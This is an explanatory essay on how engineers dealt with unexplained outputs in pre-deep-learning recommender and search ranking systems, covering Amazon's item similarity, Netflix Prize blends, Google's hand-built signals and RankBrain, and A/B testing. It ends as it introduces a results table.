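# How engineers handled unexplained behaviour in recommender and ranking systems before deep learning

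## How the systems worked, and what their builders could not explain

A recommender system picks items, such as books or films, that a particular person may want. A ranking system puts items in order, as a search engine does with web pages. Online shops, search engines and film services have used these systems since the mid-1990s. For about twenty years, most of the systems worked without deep learning, the technique behind today's large AI models. Deep learning passes data through many layers of calculation that a computer has fitted to examples.

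Before deep learning, engineers could usually follow the arithmetic of their recommender and ranking systems step by step, but they still got results they could not explain. They had to decide whether to keep such a result, correct it, hide it or look for its cause. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, face much the same decision when a model does something odd. Whether the earlier engineers' habits can guide the labs depends first on what those engineers could and could not see in their systems.

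The central idea of the period was collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in what many users bought or rated, without using the items' content. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, trace the term to the developers of Tapestry, the first recommender system. In 1994 GroupLens used the idea to predict automatically which online news articles a reader would like. By 1998 Amazon's BookMatcher service asked customers to rate books from 1 to 5 and recommended others. Search engines developed in the same years. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Brin and Page presented Google as a Stanford prototype with a database of at least 24 million pages.

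### Item-to-item collaborative filtering

The first collaborative filtering systems looked for customers whose purchases were similar to a shopper's and recommended what those customers had bought. This became too slow as shops grew. Linden, Smith and York reported in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003) that Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million items, while a well-known research data set of the time held 35,000 customers and 3,000 items. To make recommendations faster, Amazon compared items instead of customers, and did so in advance.

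For each item, the program goes through every customer who bought it and records what else they bought. It then computes a similarity between that item and each of the others recorded. It never considers pairs with no buyer in common, which saves a great deal of computation.

For the similarity itself, Linden and colleagues describe the cosine measure. Write each item as a long list of ones and zeros, with one place for each customer and a one wherever that customer bought the item. Multiply two such lists place by place, add up the results, and the total is the number of customers who bought both items. The cosine divides this total by the lengths of the two lists in the geometric sense, and for a list of ones and zeros that length is the square root of the number of buyers. So:

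similarity = buyers of both ÷ √(buyers of one × buyers of the other)

The result runs from 0, when the items have no buyer in common, to 1, when exactly the same people bought both.

Amazon's patent application for the method, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (World Intellectual Property Organization, 2000), includes a small set of purchase numbers for an item P and two others, X and Y. The last column adds the cosine calculated from those numbers.

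| Pair | Buyers of P | Buyers of the other item | Buyers of both | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and X | 300 | 300 | 20 | 20 ÷ 300 = 0.067 |
| P and Y | 300 | 30,000 | 25 | 25 ÷ 3,000 = 0.008 |

More people bought P with Y than with X, but X comes out about eight times closer to P because the division keeps a bestseller like Y from appearing beside every other item in the shop.

In the version the WIPO text describes, Amazon rebuilt the table about once a week. The program left out items with fewer than, for example, 15 buyers, deleted pairs with fewer than three buyers in common, and kept perhaps the 20 closest items for each product. When a shopper asked for recommendations, it looked up the lists for items the shopper had recently bought or rated, gave more weight to recent purchases, and added up the scores of any item that appeared on several lists. Suppose a shopper owns P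 and a newer purchase, Q, which counts double. If X scores 0.067 on P's list and 0.040 on Q's, its total is 0.067 + 2 × 0.040 = 0.147. The program sorted the totals, removed what the shopper already owned and showed the top 15 or so. It could also insert, at random places near the top, an item the shopper had recently removed from the cart without buying.

Apart from that random insertion, anyone with access to the purchase records could redo the whole calculation by hand. Amazon even let customers see which earlier purchase had led to a recommendation.

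### Latent factor models

Film services also collected star ratings, and the Netflix Prize, Netflix's public contest of 2006 to 2009, showed that a different method, the latent factor model, predicted them better. It describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers that have no assigned meaning. Koren and colleagues wrote that the list usually has 20 to 100 numbers. To predict how a user will rate a film, the program multiplies the user's first number by the film's first number, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the products.

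In practice it adds this sum to a simpler estimate. Koren and colleagues use the example of a viewer, Joe, and the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than other people. The estimate is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's particular tastes.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that the model has only two numbers for each user and film. Joe's are 0.6 and −0.4, and those of *Titanic* are −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplied out:

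(0.6 × −0.5) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = −0.30 − 0.20 = −0.50

The prediction for Joe drops from 3.9 to 3.4 stars.

The training program sets these numbers using ratings already in the data. It predicts a rating, measures the error and shifts the numbers to reduce it. If Joe gave *Titanic* 4 stars, the prediction was 0.6 too low. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring a small penalty that stops the numbers from growing too large, the rule in Koren and colleagues' article changes Joe's first number by 0.1 × 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.03, to 0.57, and his second by +0.03, to −0.37. The same rule adjusts the film's two numbers. The program then moves on to the next rating and goes through the whole set many times. The data that Netflix released for its contest held about 100 million ratings of some 18,000 films by some 480,000 users (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*).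 Joe's final numbers therefore depend directly on his ratings of all the films he rated, and indirectly on the ratings of everyone else who rated those films.

A person can sometimes give a number like the 0.57 a label. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two factors from the Netflix ratings, one factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. They chose these labels afterwards, by looking at where familiar films had landed, and they allow that other factors may be "completely uninterpretable". The labels also call for caution because reversing the sign of the first number for every user and every film leaves every prediction the same, so the ratings don't determine even which end of a scale is which.

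### Signals, weights and learned rankers

A search engine ranks pages by combining several signals, which are measured quantities such as counts of links or clicks. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each signal by a weight and add the results. For example, word match might have a weight of 5 and links a weight of 3, with both signals scaled from 0 to 1. A page with a match score of 0.9 and a links score of 0.2 gets 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1. A page with a match score of 0.6 and a links score of 0.8 gets 3.0 + 2.4 = 5.4. An engineer can see from these sums that the second page ranks higher because it gets 1.8 more points for links and only 1.5 fewer for word match.

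Real formulas were much longer, and companies kept them secret. Google research scientist Greg Corrado told Bloomberg that "hundreds" of signals went into Google's search ranking (Clark 2015, *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*). He said that all but one of them came from the insights of people in information retrieval, with "no learning" in them, and that engineers put the formula together by hand.

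The other way was to use a learned ranker, a ranking function whose weights or rules are fitted to data by an algorithm rather than set by engineers. *Telepath* (2017), a paper on large recommender systems, dates this approach to the late 1990s. Google took up machine learning early for tasks alongside ranking. Its *A decade in deep learning, and what's next* describes the company using a simple statistical form in 2001 to detect spam and suggest better spellings.

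Logistic regression is the learned ranker closest to the hand-built sum. It adds up weighted signals to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability, for instance the probability that a user will click:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the fitting program, working from a log of past clicks, produces z = −2 + 1.5 × match + 2.5 × links. The page with more links then gets z = 0.9 and a click probability of 71 per cent, and the page with the better word match gets z = −0.15 and 46 per cent. The engineer can still read each weight. Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016), in *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*, call linear models of this family widely used. They also call it "effective and interpretable" to add signals that switch on only when two conditions hold together, such as when a user who owns one app looks at another. But the engineer cannot give a reason for the fitted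 links weight of 2.5, as they could for a weight of 3 they had set by hand, because the fitted weight reflects whatever was in the click log. If two signals rise and fall together, the fitting program may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

Boosted trees depart further from the simple sum. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the signals, with a number at the end of each path. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose human raters gave a page a 4. The first tree predicts 2.5 because the page has more than a hundred links, which leaves an error of 1.5. The second tree, fitted to errors like that one, adds 0.8 because the search words appear in the title, which leaves 0.7 for later trees to reduce. After a few hundred trees, the predictions can be very accurate.

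With this method too, an engineer can print out every question and every addition, but the printout for a single score may run to hundreds of lines. One more link may raise a page's score in some trees and lower it in others, depending on the page's other signals, so the engineer can no longer point to one number as the worth of a link.

### Why the period ends around 2015 and 2016

RankBrain, which Google rolled out across its whole search engine in early 2015, was the exception among Corrado's hundreds of signals. It represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, which lets it estimate the meaning of new phrases. This was useful because about 15 per cent of each day's queries were new to Google. Corrado told Clark that within months RankBrain was the third most important signal and was helping to interpret a "very large fraction" of queries. When Google asked its search engineers to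 look at pages and guess which ones the search engine would rank on top, they were right 70 per cent of the time, while RankBrain was right 80 per cent of the time. Google's *How AI powers great search results* calls RankBrain the first deep learning system in the company's search.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a larger change at YouTube, to a system with one deep network to pick out candidate videos and another to rank them. According to a blog summary, The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the models had about a billion learned numbers, fitted to hundreds of billions of examples, and predicted watch time better than the earlier linear and tree-based methods.

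The boundary is blurred, though. Cheng and colleagues' system for Google's app store, also from 2016, combined a deep network with an old-fashioned linear model and outperformed either part alone. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues wrote in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021) that Netflix's engineers at first saw no significant gain over well-tuned older methods, and that deep learning pulled ahead only once they fed it many different kinds of data. Some Netflix Prize contestants had already used small neural networks. Two of the most heavily used ranking systems in the world came to depend on deep learning in 2015 and 2016, but engineers had been working with numbers that had no meaning since latent factor models introduced them years before.

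### Tracing an output and knowing its cause

Complicated arithmetic is only part of the reason a system's output puzzles the people who run it. In the purchase table, P and X each have 300 buyers, with 20 in common, which gives a similarity of 0.067. An engineer could check every step of that calculation and list the twenty accounts by name. Suppose that P is a book on beekeeping and X a set of jazz recordings, and a manager asks why the shop recommends one to buyers of the other. "Because twenty people bought both" correctly describes the calculation, but it does not explain why those people bought both.

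There are several possible reasons, and they call for different responses. A radio programme may have featured both items, in which case the recommendation is good and the shop should keep it. Several people may share each account, which the WIPO text mentions as normal, so that one person's interest in bees and another's in jazz appear in the same purchase history. The catalogue may also be wrong. Amazon's method treats the hardback and paperback of a book as one title, and an error in that matching could credit a book with the sales of an unrelated one. Or the recommender itself may be the cause. If the site shows X beside P, some customers will buy X because they saw it there, and those purchases will strengthen the link between the two in the next week's table. Steck and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a key challenge for recommender systems in real use. Any of these causes would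 produce the same 0.067, so the calculation cannot show which one is responsible.

An *unexplained output* is one whose cause the people who run the system cannot identify when they first see it. The cause that matters is the *root cause*, meaning the fault or fact whose removal would stop the behaviour and others of its kind. If the catalogue has merged two titles by mistake, fixing the matching process removes the odd pair and any others the same error created, but deleting X from P's list removes only one pair and leaves the error in place.

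The words "when they first meet it" are there to include cases that engineers later solved. If an engineer traced an unexplained output to a bad catalogue entry within an hour, the case still counts, because the output was unexplained until then. Counting only unsolved cases would leave out these successes and make engineers look worse at finding causes than they were.

An output counts as unexplained only if somebody noticed it and wondered about it. Without that condition, almost every recommendation Amazon ever made would qualify, because nobody knows why most people buy most things. The condition excludes the millions of pairs in the table that nobody looked at, which keeps the definition narrow enough to use, but it also excludes faults whose results look sensible. Engineers wonder about results that look strange, so a catalogue error that linked two gardening books could stay in a system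 for years without producing a single unexplained output.

Outside researchers may be puzzled by behaviour that a system's builders can explain. In the Netflix ratings, the average began to rise noticeably around the start of 2004. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest a change in how Netflix defined the ratings, the introduction of a recommender system or a shift in the customer base, but say the reason "is not known". Each quarterly average can be traced to individual, dated ratings, but these don't show why the average rose. However, Feuerverger and colleagues were statisticians working from a public data set. Netflix's own staff may have known what the company changed that winter, and if so, the rise was never unexplained to the people who ran the system.

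### What the public could not see and what the builders could not see

Debate about opaque algorithms often treats these two groups as one. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell separated them by sorting opacity into three kinds, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes in some detail. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect itself. The second is lack of training, since most people cannot read or write code. The third is scale, where an algorithm works with so many quantities at once that its calculations do not fit the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this third kind "cognitive mismatch". It would remain even if the code were public and the reader an expert.

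The distinction between secrecy, lack of training and scale fits the systems of this period well. Secrecy explains why a website's owner could not tell why Google had moved the site down a page, but it did not hinder engineers with access to the formula. Lack of training affected customers, journalists and no doubt some executives at the companies. Only scale made the systems hard for their builders to understand. The problem was slight in a two-signal formula, considerable in a few hundred boosted trees, and present from the start in a latent factor model with a hundred unlabelled numbers for each film.

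*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that Burrell wanted the kinds of opacity kept apart because each calls for a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests countering secrecy with laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems, and lack of training with better education and independent experts who can advise the people affected. It suggests countering the opacity that comes from scale with models that are easier to interpret, even if they are less accurate.

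The bees and jazz example does not fit any of these. The engineer has the code and the training to understand it, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Burrell notes that an algorithm's inputs may be unknown or only partly known, which comes close, but here every purchase is known. The explanation depends on a fact about the customers, the catalogue or the website's own influence, which the table does not contain because it only counts purchases. The remedy for scale, replacing the system with one that is easier to interpret, would not supply that fact, and a similar-items table is already about as simple as a recommender gets. To find the cause, somebody has to examine the accounts, the catalogue and the history of what the site displayed, which takes time that a company may prefer to spend on something else.

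Engineers of the period dealt with unexplained outputs, or tried to avoid having them, in five ways:

- *Building for explanation*: they chose a design whose results they could account for, sometimes at the price of a weaker system.
- *Accepting what tested well*: they kept a result they could not explain because it improved a metric, often in an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the outcome.
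- *Patching*: they made a change that corrected the output without requiring anyone to know its root cause.
- *Suppression*: they stopped the output from being shown and left in place whatever produced it.
- *Searching for the cause*: they investigated an anomaly that somebody had already noticed, or carried out an audit, a planned search for faults that nobody had yet reported.

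## Building a ranking system so that engineers could explain it

In 2008 Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told Anand Rajaraman that the company still used a hand-built ranking formula, which combined about 200 signals. He said Google's best learned model was now as good as the formula, and sometimes better, on the company's own measures of search quality. Rajaraman wrote about this on his blog, and *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reprints the passage. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), Google ran the model in parallel with the formula but did not fully trust it.

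Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, because the experts who had written the formula believed they could do better than a machine. The other was a fear that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on searches very unlike its training data. Suppose that nearly all the searches in the data are two or three words long, and the model learns to rely on finding those words in a page's title. If somebody then pastes in a thirty-word error message, no title contains it, and the model falls back on rules fitted to a handful of odd cases. Google's search team thought a hand-built formula was less likely to fail in this way. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, the Google researchers D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe similar trouble outside search, such as image models that turn out to be surprisingly sensitive to irrelevant features in real use.

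Evidence that Google avoided a learned model because engineers could not explain it comes from later, and from people at the company other than Norvig, who gave two different reasons. Amit Singhal joined Google in 2000, rewrote the founders' original ranking algorithm and led search until February 2016 (MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves*). The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reported that he had approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, because it could be unpredictable and its workings were hard to see. A year later, Gary Illyes of Google told a conference that machine learning would not take over most of the ranking algorithms because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017)). Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified in 2023 that Google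 had for years declined to use AI in ranking because it believed that people should build and understand the system. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) dates the change of policy to 2015, based on his testimony.

These accounts agree with each other, but all of them come at least seven years after Norvig's. Google's engineers may have cared all along about being able to explain the system's behaviour, or they may have first made the choice for other reasons and only later settled on this as the usual explanation for it.

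### How engineers shaped a signal

The most detailed description of the method is the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the government's antitrust case against Google. Hyung-Jin Kim, who had started Google's page quality team 17 years earlier, said that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and a later system, DeepRank. They could therefore analyse and adjust the hand-crafted signals. He said they worked this way because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

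One of the quantities Kim called fundamental is how long a searcher stays on a page before going back to the results. The raw number of seconds would make a poor score, since a page that holds someone for twenty minutes is not forty times better than one that holds them for thirty seconds. So the engineer passes the number through a curve, often a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

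Here t is the time in seconds, k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and m is the threshold, the point at which the score reaches one half. With k at 0.1, an invented value, two choices of threshold give these scores:

| Time on page | Score with threshold at 30 seconds | Score with threshold at 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 60 seconds | 0.95 | 0.88 |
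| 300 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first minute or so, extra time adds almost nothing. An engineer can see from the curve, before changing the threshold, that moving it mostly affects pages that people leave quickly.

Choosing the threshold was the laborious part. In the extreme case, Kim said, an engineer looked at the data and picked the midpoint by hand. For most signals, Google ran a regression on data such as page content, clicks and the judgements of paid human raters to find the numbers that fit the data best. For instance, if raters approved of about half the pages on which people stayed for thirty seconds, the regression would put the threshold near thirty seconds.

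So even "hand-crafted" signals were partly learned from data. In 2015 Greg Corrado had told Clark that there was "no learning" in any signal but RankBrain, which doesn't fit very well with Kim's description or with a Google slide reproduced in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*. According to the slide, a million human judgements are more than enough to tune the curves using RankLab, an internal tool, and human judgement. The real difference from a learned ranker was scale, since a program fitted only a few numbers at a time, on a curve that an engineer had chosen and could plot.

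Google then had to combine the signals. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak said there were more than 100 raw signals. Google takes their logarithms, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up into a smaller number of top-level signals. With a weight of 0.5, doubling a raw signal adds 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 points, whatever the values of the other signals. Each signal's effect is also monotonic, meaning that raising the signal always moves a page's score in the same direction, which boosted trees don't guarantee.

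During the call Nayak searched for the name of a computer scientist and opened an internal debugging window. It listed the ten results with a score for each top-level signal, and it could set any two results side by side. Suppose, with invented scores, that a copied article outranks the original:

| Top-level signal | Copy | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the query | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
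| Clicks | 2.6 | 1.1 | +1.5 |
| Page quality | 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Total | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 |

The engineer can see at once that clicks put the copy ahead, and can go on to ask why it gets so many.

Nayak described a fault in an early version of a click signal, which compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. People tend to click whatever is at the top, so a page in first place got a good click score because of its position, and the score then helped to keep it there. A Google engineer changed the calculation to allow for position. One way to do this is to divide a page's click rate by the usual rate for its position. If first place normally gets 30 clicks per 100 showings and second place 15, a first-placed page with 30 clicks scores 1.0 and a second-placed page with 21 scores 1.4. In a case like this, an engineer can see from the readable formula which signal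 to look at, but the formula doesn't contain the root cause, which is that searchers favour the top link.

Kim also said that Google could change how a signal responds to edge cases when a result drew media or public attention. His examples are blacked out in the public version of the notes, but Nayak mentioned one such result, a Holocaust denier's page that ranked first for "did the Holocaust occur". A formula that engineers could read made it easier to find out why a page ranked too high and to base an adjustment on that diagnosis. It also made it easier to push the page down without a diagnosis, because an engineer only needed to know which threshold to move.

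Google stood to gain if its signals looked like the work of human engineers. When Kim and Nayak spoke, the judge in the antitrust case was considering whether to make Google share search data with its competitors. Google's lawyers were on both calls, and Kim repeatedly stressed how much work the curves and thresholds had taken and how easily a rival could copy them from the data. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a filing that sharing Google's index data carried no such risk. According to the marketing firm Momentic, the court declined in September 2025 to make Google hand over its popularity and quality signals, which it considered "largely a product of engineering and innovation". Still, Illyes had given the same reason for avoiding machine learning three years before the government sued, so the lawsuit can't have been where that reason came from.

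### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the Google accounts amount to an argument in four steps:

1. A search engine is certain to produce faults.
2. To repair a fault, engineers must know where in the system it lies.
3. A learned ranker hides that place, and a hand-built formula shows it.
4. So it is worth accepting somewhat less accurate results in exchange for a formula that engineers can repair.

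Nearly everyone would agree that a ranking system will produce faults. New queries arrive every day, complaints about results such as those for the query "Jew" reached the press early on, and some people produce bad pages on purpose. Kim recalled content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands on every topic. But the certainty of faults doesn't favour either design, since a more accurate learned ranker might produce fewer of them.

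Google would have to answer that its accuracy measures missed the faults it feared most. Nayak gave the example of testing a change on 15,000 queries whose results human raters had scored. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, and a new ranker falls from 80 to 0 on one of those queries. The average drops by 80 ÷ 15,000, or about 0.005 points. Nayak estimated in the Search Engine Land article that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the average by about half a point. A learned ranker could therefore match the formula on the metrics, as Norvig described, and still return appalling results for a few queries. This is the best reason to think the search team's caution was more than hubris.

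Engineers can repair a learned ranker without locating the fault, by giving it better examples. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, worked largely this way. In 2019 two members of its staff estimated that machine learning made up more than 90 per cent of its core ranking, with LambdaMART, a boosted-tree method, at the centre (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019). One of them, Frédéric Dubut, said elsewhere that the aim was to rank pages in the order that people following Bing's written guidelines would choose, and that only a system that generalised well could do this for the whole web (Search Engine Roundtable). When such a ranker gets something wrong, engineers can collect more human judgements on similar queries, retrain it and test the new version on users.

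Google did much the same with the search engine its own employees use. *How to provide better search results with AI ranking* (Saltonstall and Herrmann, 2021) describes an old formula with "literally hundreds" of weights and factors. Staff adjusted these by hand and also had to maintain separate lists of synonyms, so that "Covid" and "Coronavirus" would bring up the same pages. In 2018 the team switched to a learned ranker, which it retrains continuously on the previous four weeks of searches and clicks. A fairly small team now releases a new version every day. The stakes are lower than in public search, however, because the users are colleagues, few of whom have a reason to manipulate the ranking, and a bad result is unlikely to make the news.

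Kim said that Microsoft's complex learned functions made it hard to know where to go to fix something, and that this gave Google a big advantage. But he was describing a competitor's system from outside. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak agreed that both companies' systems were mostly proprietary, and said that he could only "hazard a guess" at the details of Microsoft's. Bing shows that a large search engine can run on a learned ranker, but Kim offered no figures on whether its engineers took longer than Google's to fix a bad result.

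Faults can also be hard to find in a hand-built formula. Google used to speak of more than 200 signals, and its engineer Matt Cutts once said that many of them had over 50 variations, which is how a figure of 10,000 ranking factors began circulating in 2010. Even 200 signals make 19,900 pairs. Adding the signals up keeps their contributions separate within one calculation, but they still affect each other over time. A change to the link signal moves pages, which changes what people click, and the clicks feed another signal. Nikhil Dandekar, who worked on Bing's ranking from 2007 to 2013, argues that a simple hand-written rule is easier to understand than a learned system, but that a well-designed learned system is easier to understand than a complicated set of rules. In *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?*, he expects a search engine's complexity to rise as engineers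 add rules and to fall whenever they replace a complicated set of rules with machine learning.

The content farms exposed a different kind of problem, which engineers could not have found by reading the ranking formula because it came from something Google had left out. Between 2009 and 2011 Google received many complaints about low-quality pages while its measure of relevance kept going up, as its engineer Paul Haahr told a conference in 2016 (Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* (2016)). The farms' articles matched what people searched for, but Google was not measuring quality separately and had to develop a new metric to do so.

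Some learned rankers are easier to interpret than others. A generalized additive model gives each signal its own curve and adds up the results, much like Google's formula, but a program fits the curves from data. Engineers can still plot each one. *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (2020) describes these models as more flexible than linear models and easier to interpret than deep networks. It also notes that few studies had tried to build rankers that were understandable from the start; most work on the subject tried to explain an opaque ranker after the fact.

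Google didn't sacrifice some accuracy for easier repair in all its systems. Its advertising system relied heavily on machine learning, and in 2013 Google engineers published a paper on predicting ad clicks with logistic regression over an enormous number of features. This reliance grew, and by 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *How AI shapes Google's Search Ads rankings revealed in trial exhibit*, learned models contributed 85 to 90 per cent of the incremental long-term revenue per thousand ad impressions.

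Google may have treated ads and search differently because success is easier to measure in ads. An advertiser usually pays when somebody clicks, so the ad system needs to predict clicks, and the next day's clicks show how well it did. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks in ordinary search because people can manipulate them and they are a poor measure of what helps the user. The company was willing to let an algorithm set the weights when it had a reliable measure of success, and otherwise wanted engineers to be able to check the reasoning. If Norvig was right about the metrics, Google gave up very little accuracy in 2008 by insisting that engineers be able to do this for search.

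### What changed with RankBrain

In 2015 Corrado told Clark that switching RankBrain off would hurt users as much as "forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia". The project had begun with about five engineers and taken a year, much of it spent making sure that the system ranked things correctly. Search Engine Land's *Google uses RankBrain for every search, impacts rankings of "lots" of them* reported that Google used RankBrain on less than 15 per cent of queries in 2015 and on all of them by mid-2016. Between those dates, Singhal retired and John Giannandrea, who had led Google's machine learning work, took over search.

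Google's ranking engineers could not fully explain what was now its third most important signal. "We understand how it works but not as much what it's doing," Haahr told the 2016 conference.

Google's engineers could limit which results RankBrain affected. According to Nayak's 2023 testimony, Google first uses its index to find tens of thousands of pages that match a query. Traditional signals cut these to several hundred, and most of the deep learning systems adjust the scores only after that. RankBrain looks at just the top 20 or 30 results, partly because it takes a lot of computation to run. If a strange page ranks first, an engineer with the scores from before and after that step can tell whether RankBrain put it there. If it did, the engineer may not learn why, but can rule out the rest of the system. Nayak told the court that handing all of ranking to deep learning would make it "very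 hard to control".

Google's engineers also tried to recover some of the explainability they had given up. DeepRank, which followed RankBrain, uses BERT, a Google language model. Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to state crisply what. By the time of his 2025 call, engineers had found that they could break its output into parts resembling the traditional signals, and that combining the two gave better results. Kim described a version called eDeepRank as an attempt to make such signals more transparent, though he said he knew few details.

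Google has continued to keep opaque models separate from the main ranking system. Nikola Todorovic, a Google engineering director, said that the filter for explicit content was one of the first parts of search to get such models because engineers could work on it without disturbing the main ranking (Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*). AI Overviews, the written summaries above the results, still draw on what he called "old school" retrieval and ranking. But the separation has never been complete, since RankEmbed, a deep learning system, already helps choose which pages are considered for ranking. Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking search from the ground up, with large language models in a more prominent role. If those models take over both finding and ranking pages, engineers will no longer have a readable set of scores from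 an earlier stage to compare with the final order.

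## Accepting unexplained results because they tested well

Shops, film services and other search engines often worked more like Google's advertising business than its search team. Their engineers launched a new version of the system if it raised the number the company cared about, even when nobody could say why it worked.

Engineers could measure a gain on live users, as Microsoft did with A/B tests on Bing, or on old data held out from training, as Netflix did in the Netflix Prize.

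### How an A/B test decides a launch

In an A/B test, one random group of users keeps the existing version of the system while another gets the new one. Both versions run at the same time, so a public holiday or a big news story affects the two groups alike. Ronny Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation group, said in *Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) that only the change itself or chance can then explain a difference in the metric.

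A short calculation deals with chance. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, give an example in which about half the members in each group keep their subscriptions and Netflix wants to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. With 2 million members in each group, the typical gap due to chance alone is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 2,000,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

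A gap of 0.1 points is twice that. Chance produces a gap at least this large slightly less than one time in twenty, and one in twenty is the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant. With only 200,000 members in each group, the typical chance gap would be about 0.16 points, so Netflix could not tell a real difference of 0.1 points from chance.

The calculation uses only the number of people in each group and the number who stayed, so the engineers could run the same test on a program whose code they had never read.

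Kohavi concluded that controlled experiments "tell you which variant won, not why", and illustrated this with James Lind, the eighteenth-century naval doctor who tested remedies for scurvy. Lind divided twelve sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar or sea water. The two sailors who got oranges and lemons recovered, but Lind did not understand why. He later tried treating scurvy with lemon juice concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin C.

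A shop can make Lind's mistake with a recommender. Suppose it tests a new version in December and sales rise by 2 per cent. The new version may be better at matching products to people, or it may favour cheap gifts, in which case the gain will disappear in January. The shop can't tell which explanation is right from the December sales increase alone.

Companies could not have investigated every change that tested well. By the end of 2016 Microsoft was finishing tests of about 300 changes a week, and a Bing user was in more than 15 experiments at once. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes five puzzling results that Microsoft explained, each after several people had worked on it for weeks or months.

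### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10 per cent more accurately than Cinematch, its own recommender. Netflix wanted better recommendations, but the accuracy of predicted ratings was easier to measure. Xavier Amatriain of Netflix called this accuracy a "proxy question" in *Big & Personal* (2013).

The measure was root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. If a program misses one rating by 0.5 stars and another by 1.5, the result is √((0.25 + 2.25) ÷ 2) = 1.12. That is more than the average miss of 1.0 because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, Cinematch scored 0.9525, which put the target at 0.8572.

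Netflix held back about 2.8 million ratings. It used half to score entries on a public leaderboard and the other half, which it kept secret, to decide the winner. That way nobody could win by tuning a program to the leaderboard.

The leading teams soon found that a blend of many models beat any single one. Suppose a customer gives a film 4 stars, one model predicts 3.4 and another predicts 4.4. The average is 3.9, which is closer than either prediction because the errors partly cancel. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) recounts how BellKor, a team that started at AT&T Labs, won the first annual progress prize in 2007 with a weighted sum of 107 sets of predictions.

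*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how the BigChaos team, which later joined BellKor, stopped trying to make each model as accurate as possible and instead tuned it to improve the blended prediction. In large blends, the individual models tended to get worse at predicting ratings while the combined prediction got better. The program that fitted the final weights could give a model a negative weight, so that a higher prediction from that model lowered the final one.

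Some of the quantities BigChaos calculated for each customer were odd, such as the average length of the titles they had rated and the percentage of those titles that contained a number. Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert made up a third team, Pragmatic Theory. In *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), they acknowledged that some of their predictors "may not have a proper theoretical or psychological grounding" and said they had selected them for what they added to the accuracy of the blend.

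In November 2008 the New York Times Magazine reported that Chris Volinsky of BellKor admitted his team's program had become a black box. The team had written every part of it and could presumably have listed what each model contributed to a prediction. But the program combined a hundred overlapping models, some built to correct the errors of others, so the team would have learned very little from such a list about why a particular customer would like a particular film.

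Most of the improvement did not require such a large blend. The table gives the error on the leaderboard ratings, where Cinematch's error was 0.9514. The improvements for the two simplest entries and the error for the 2007 blend are calculated from the published figures.

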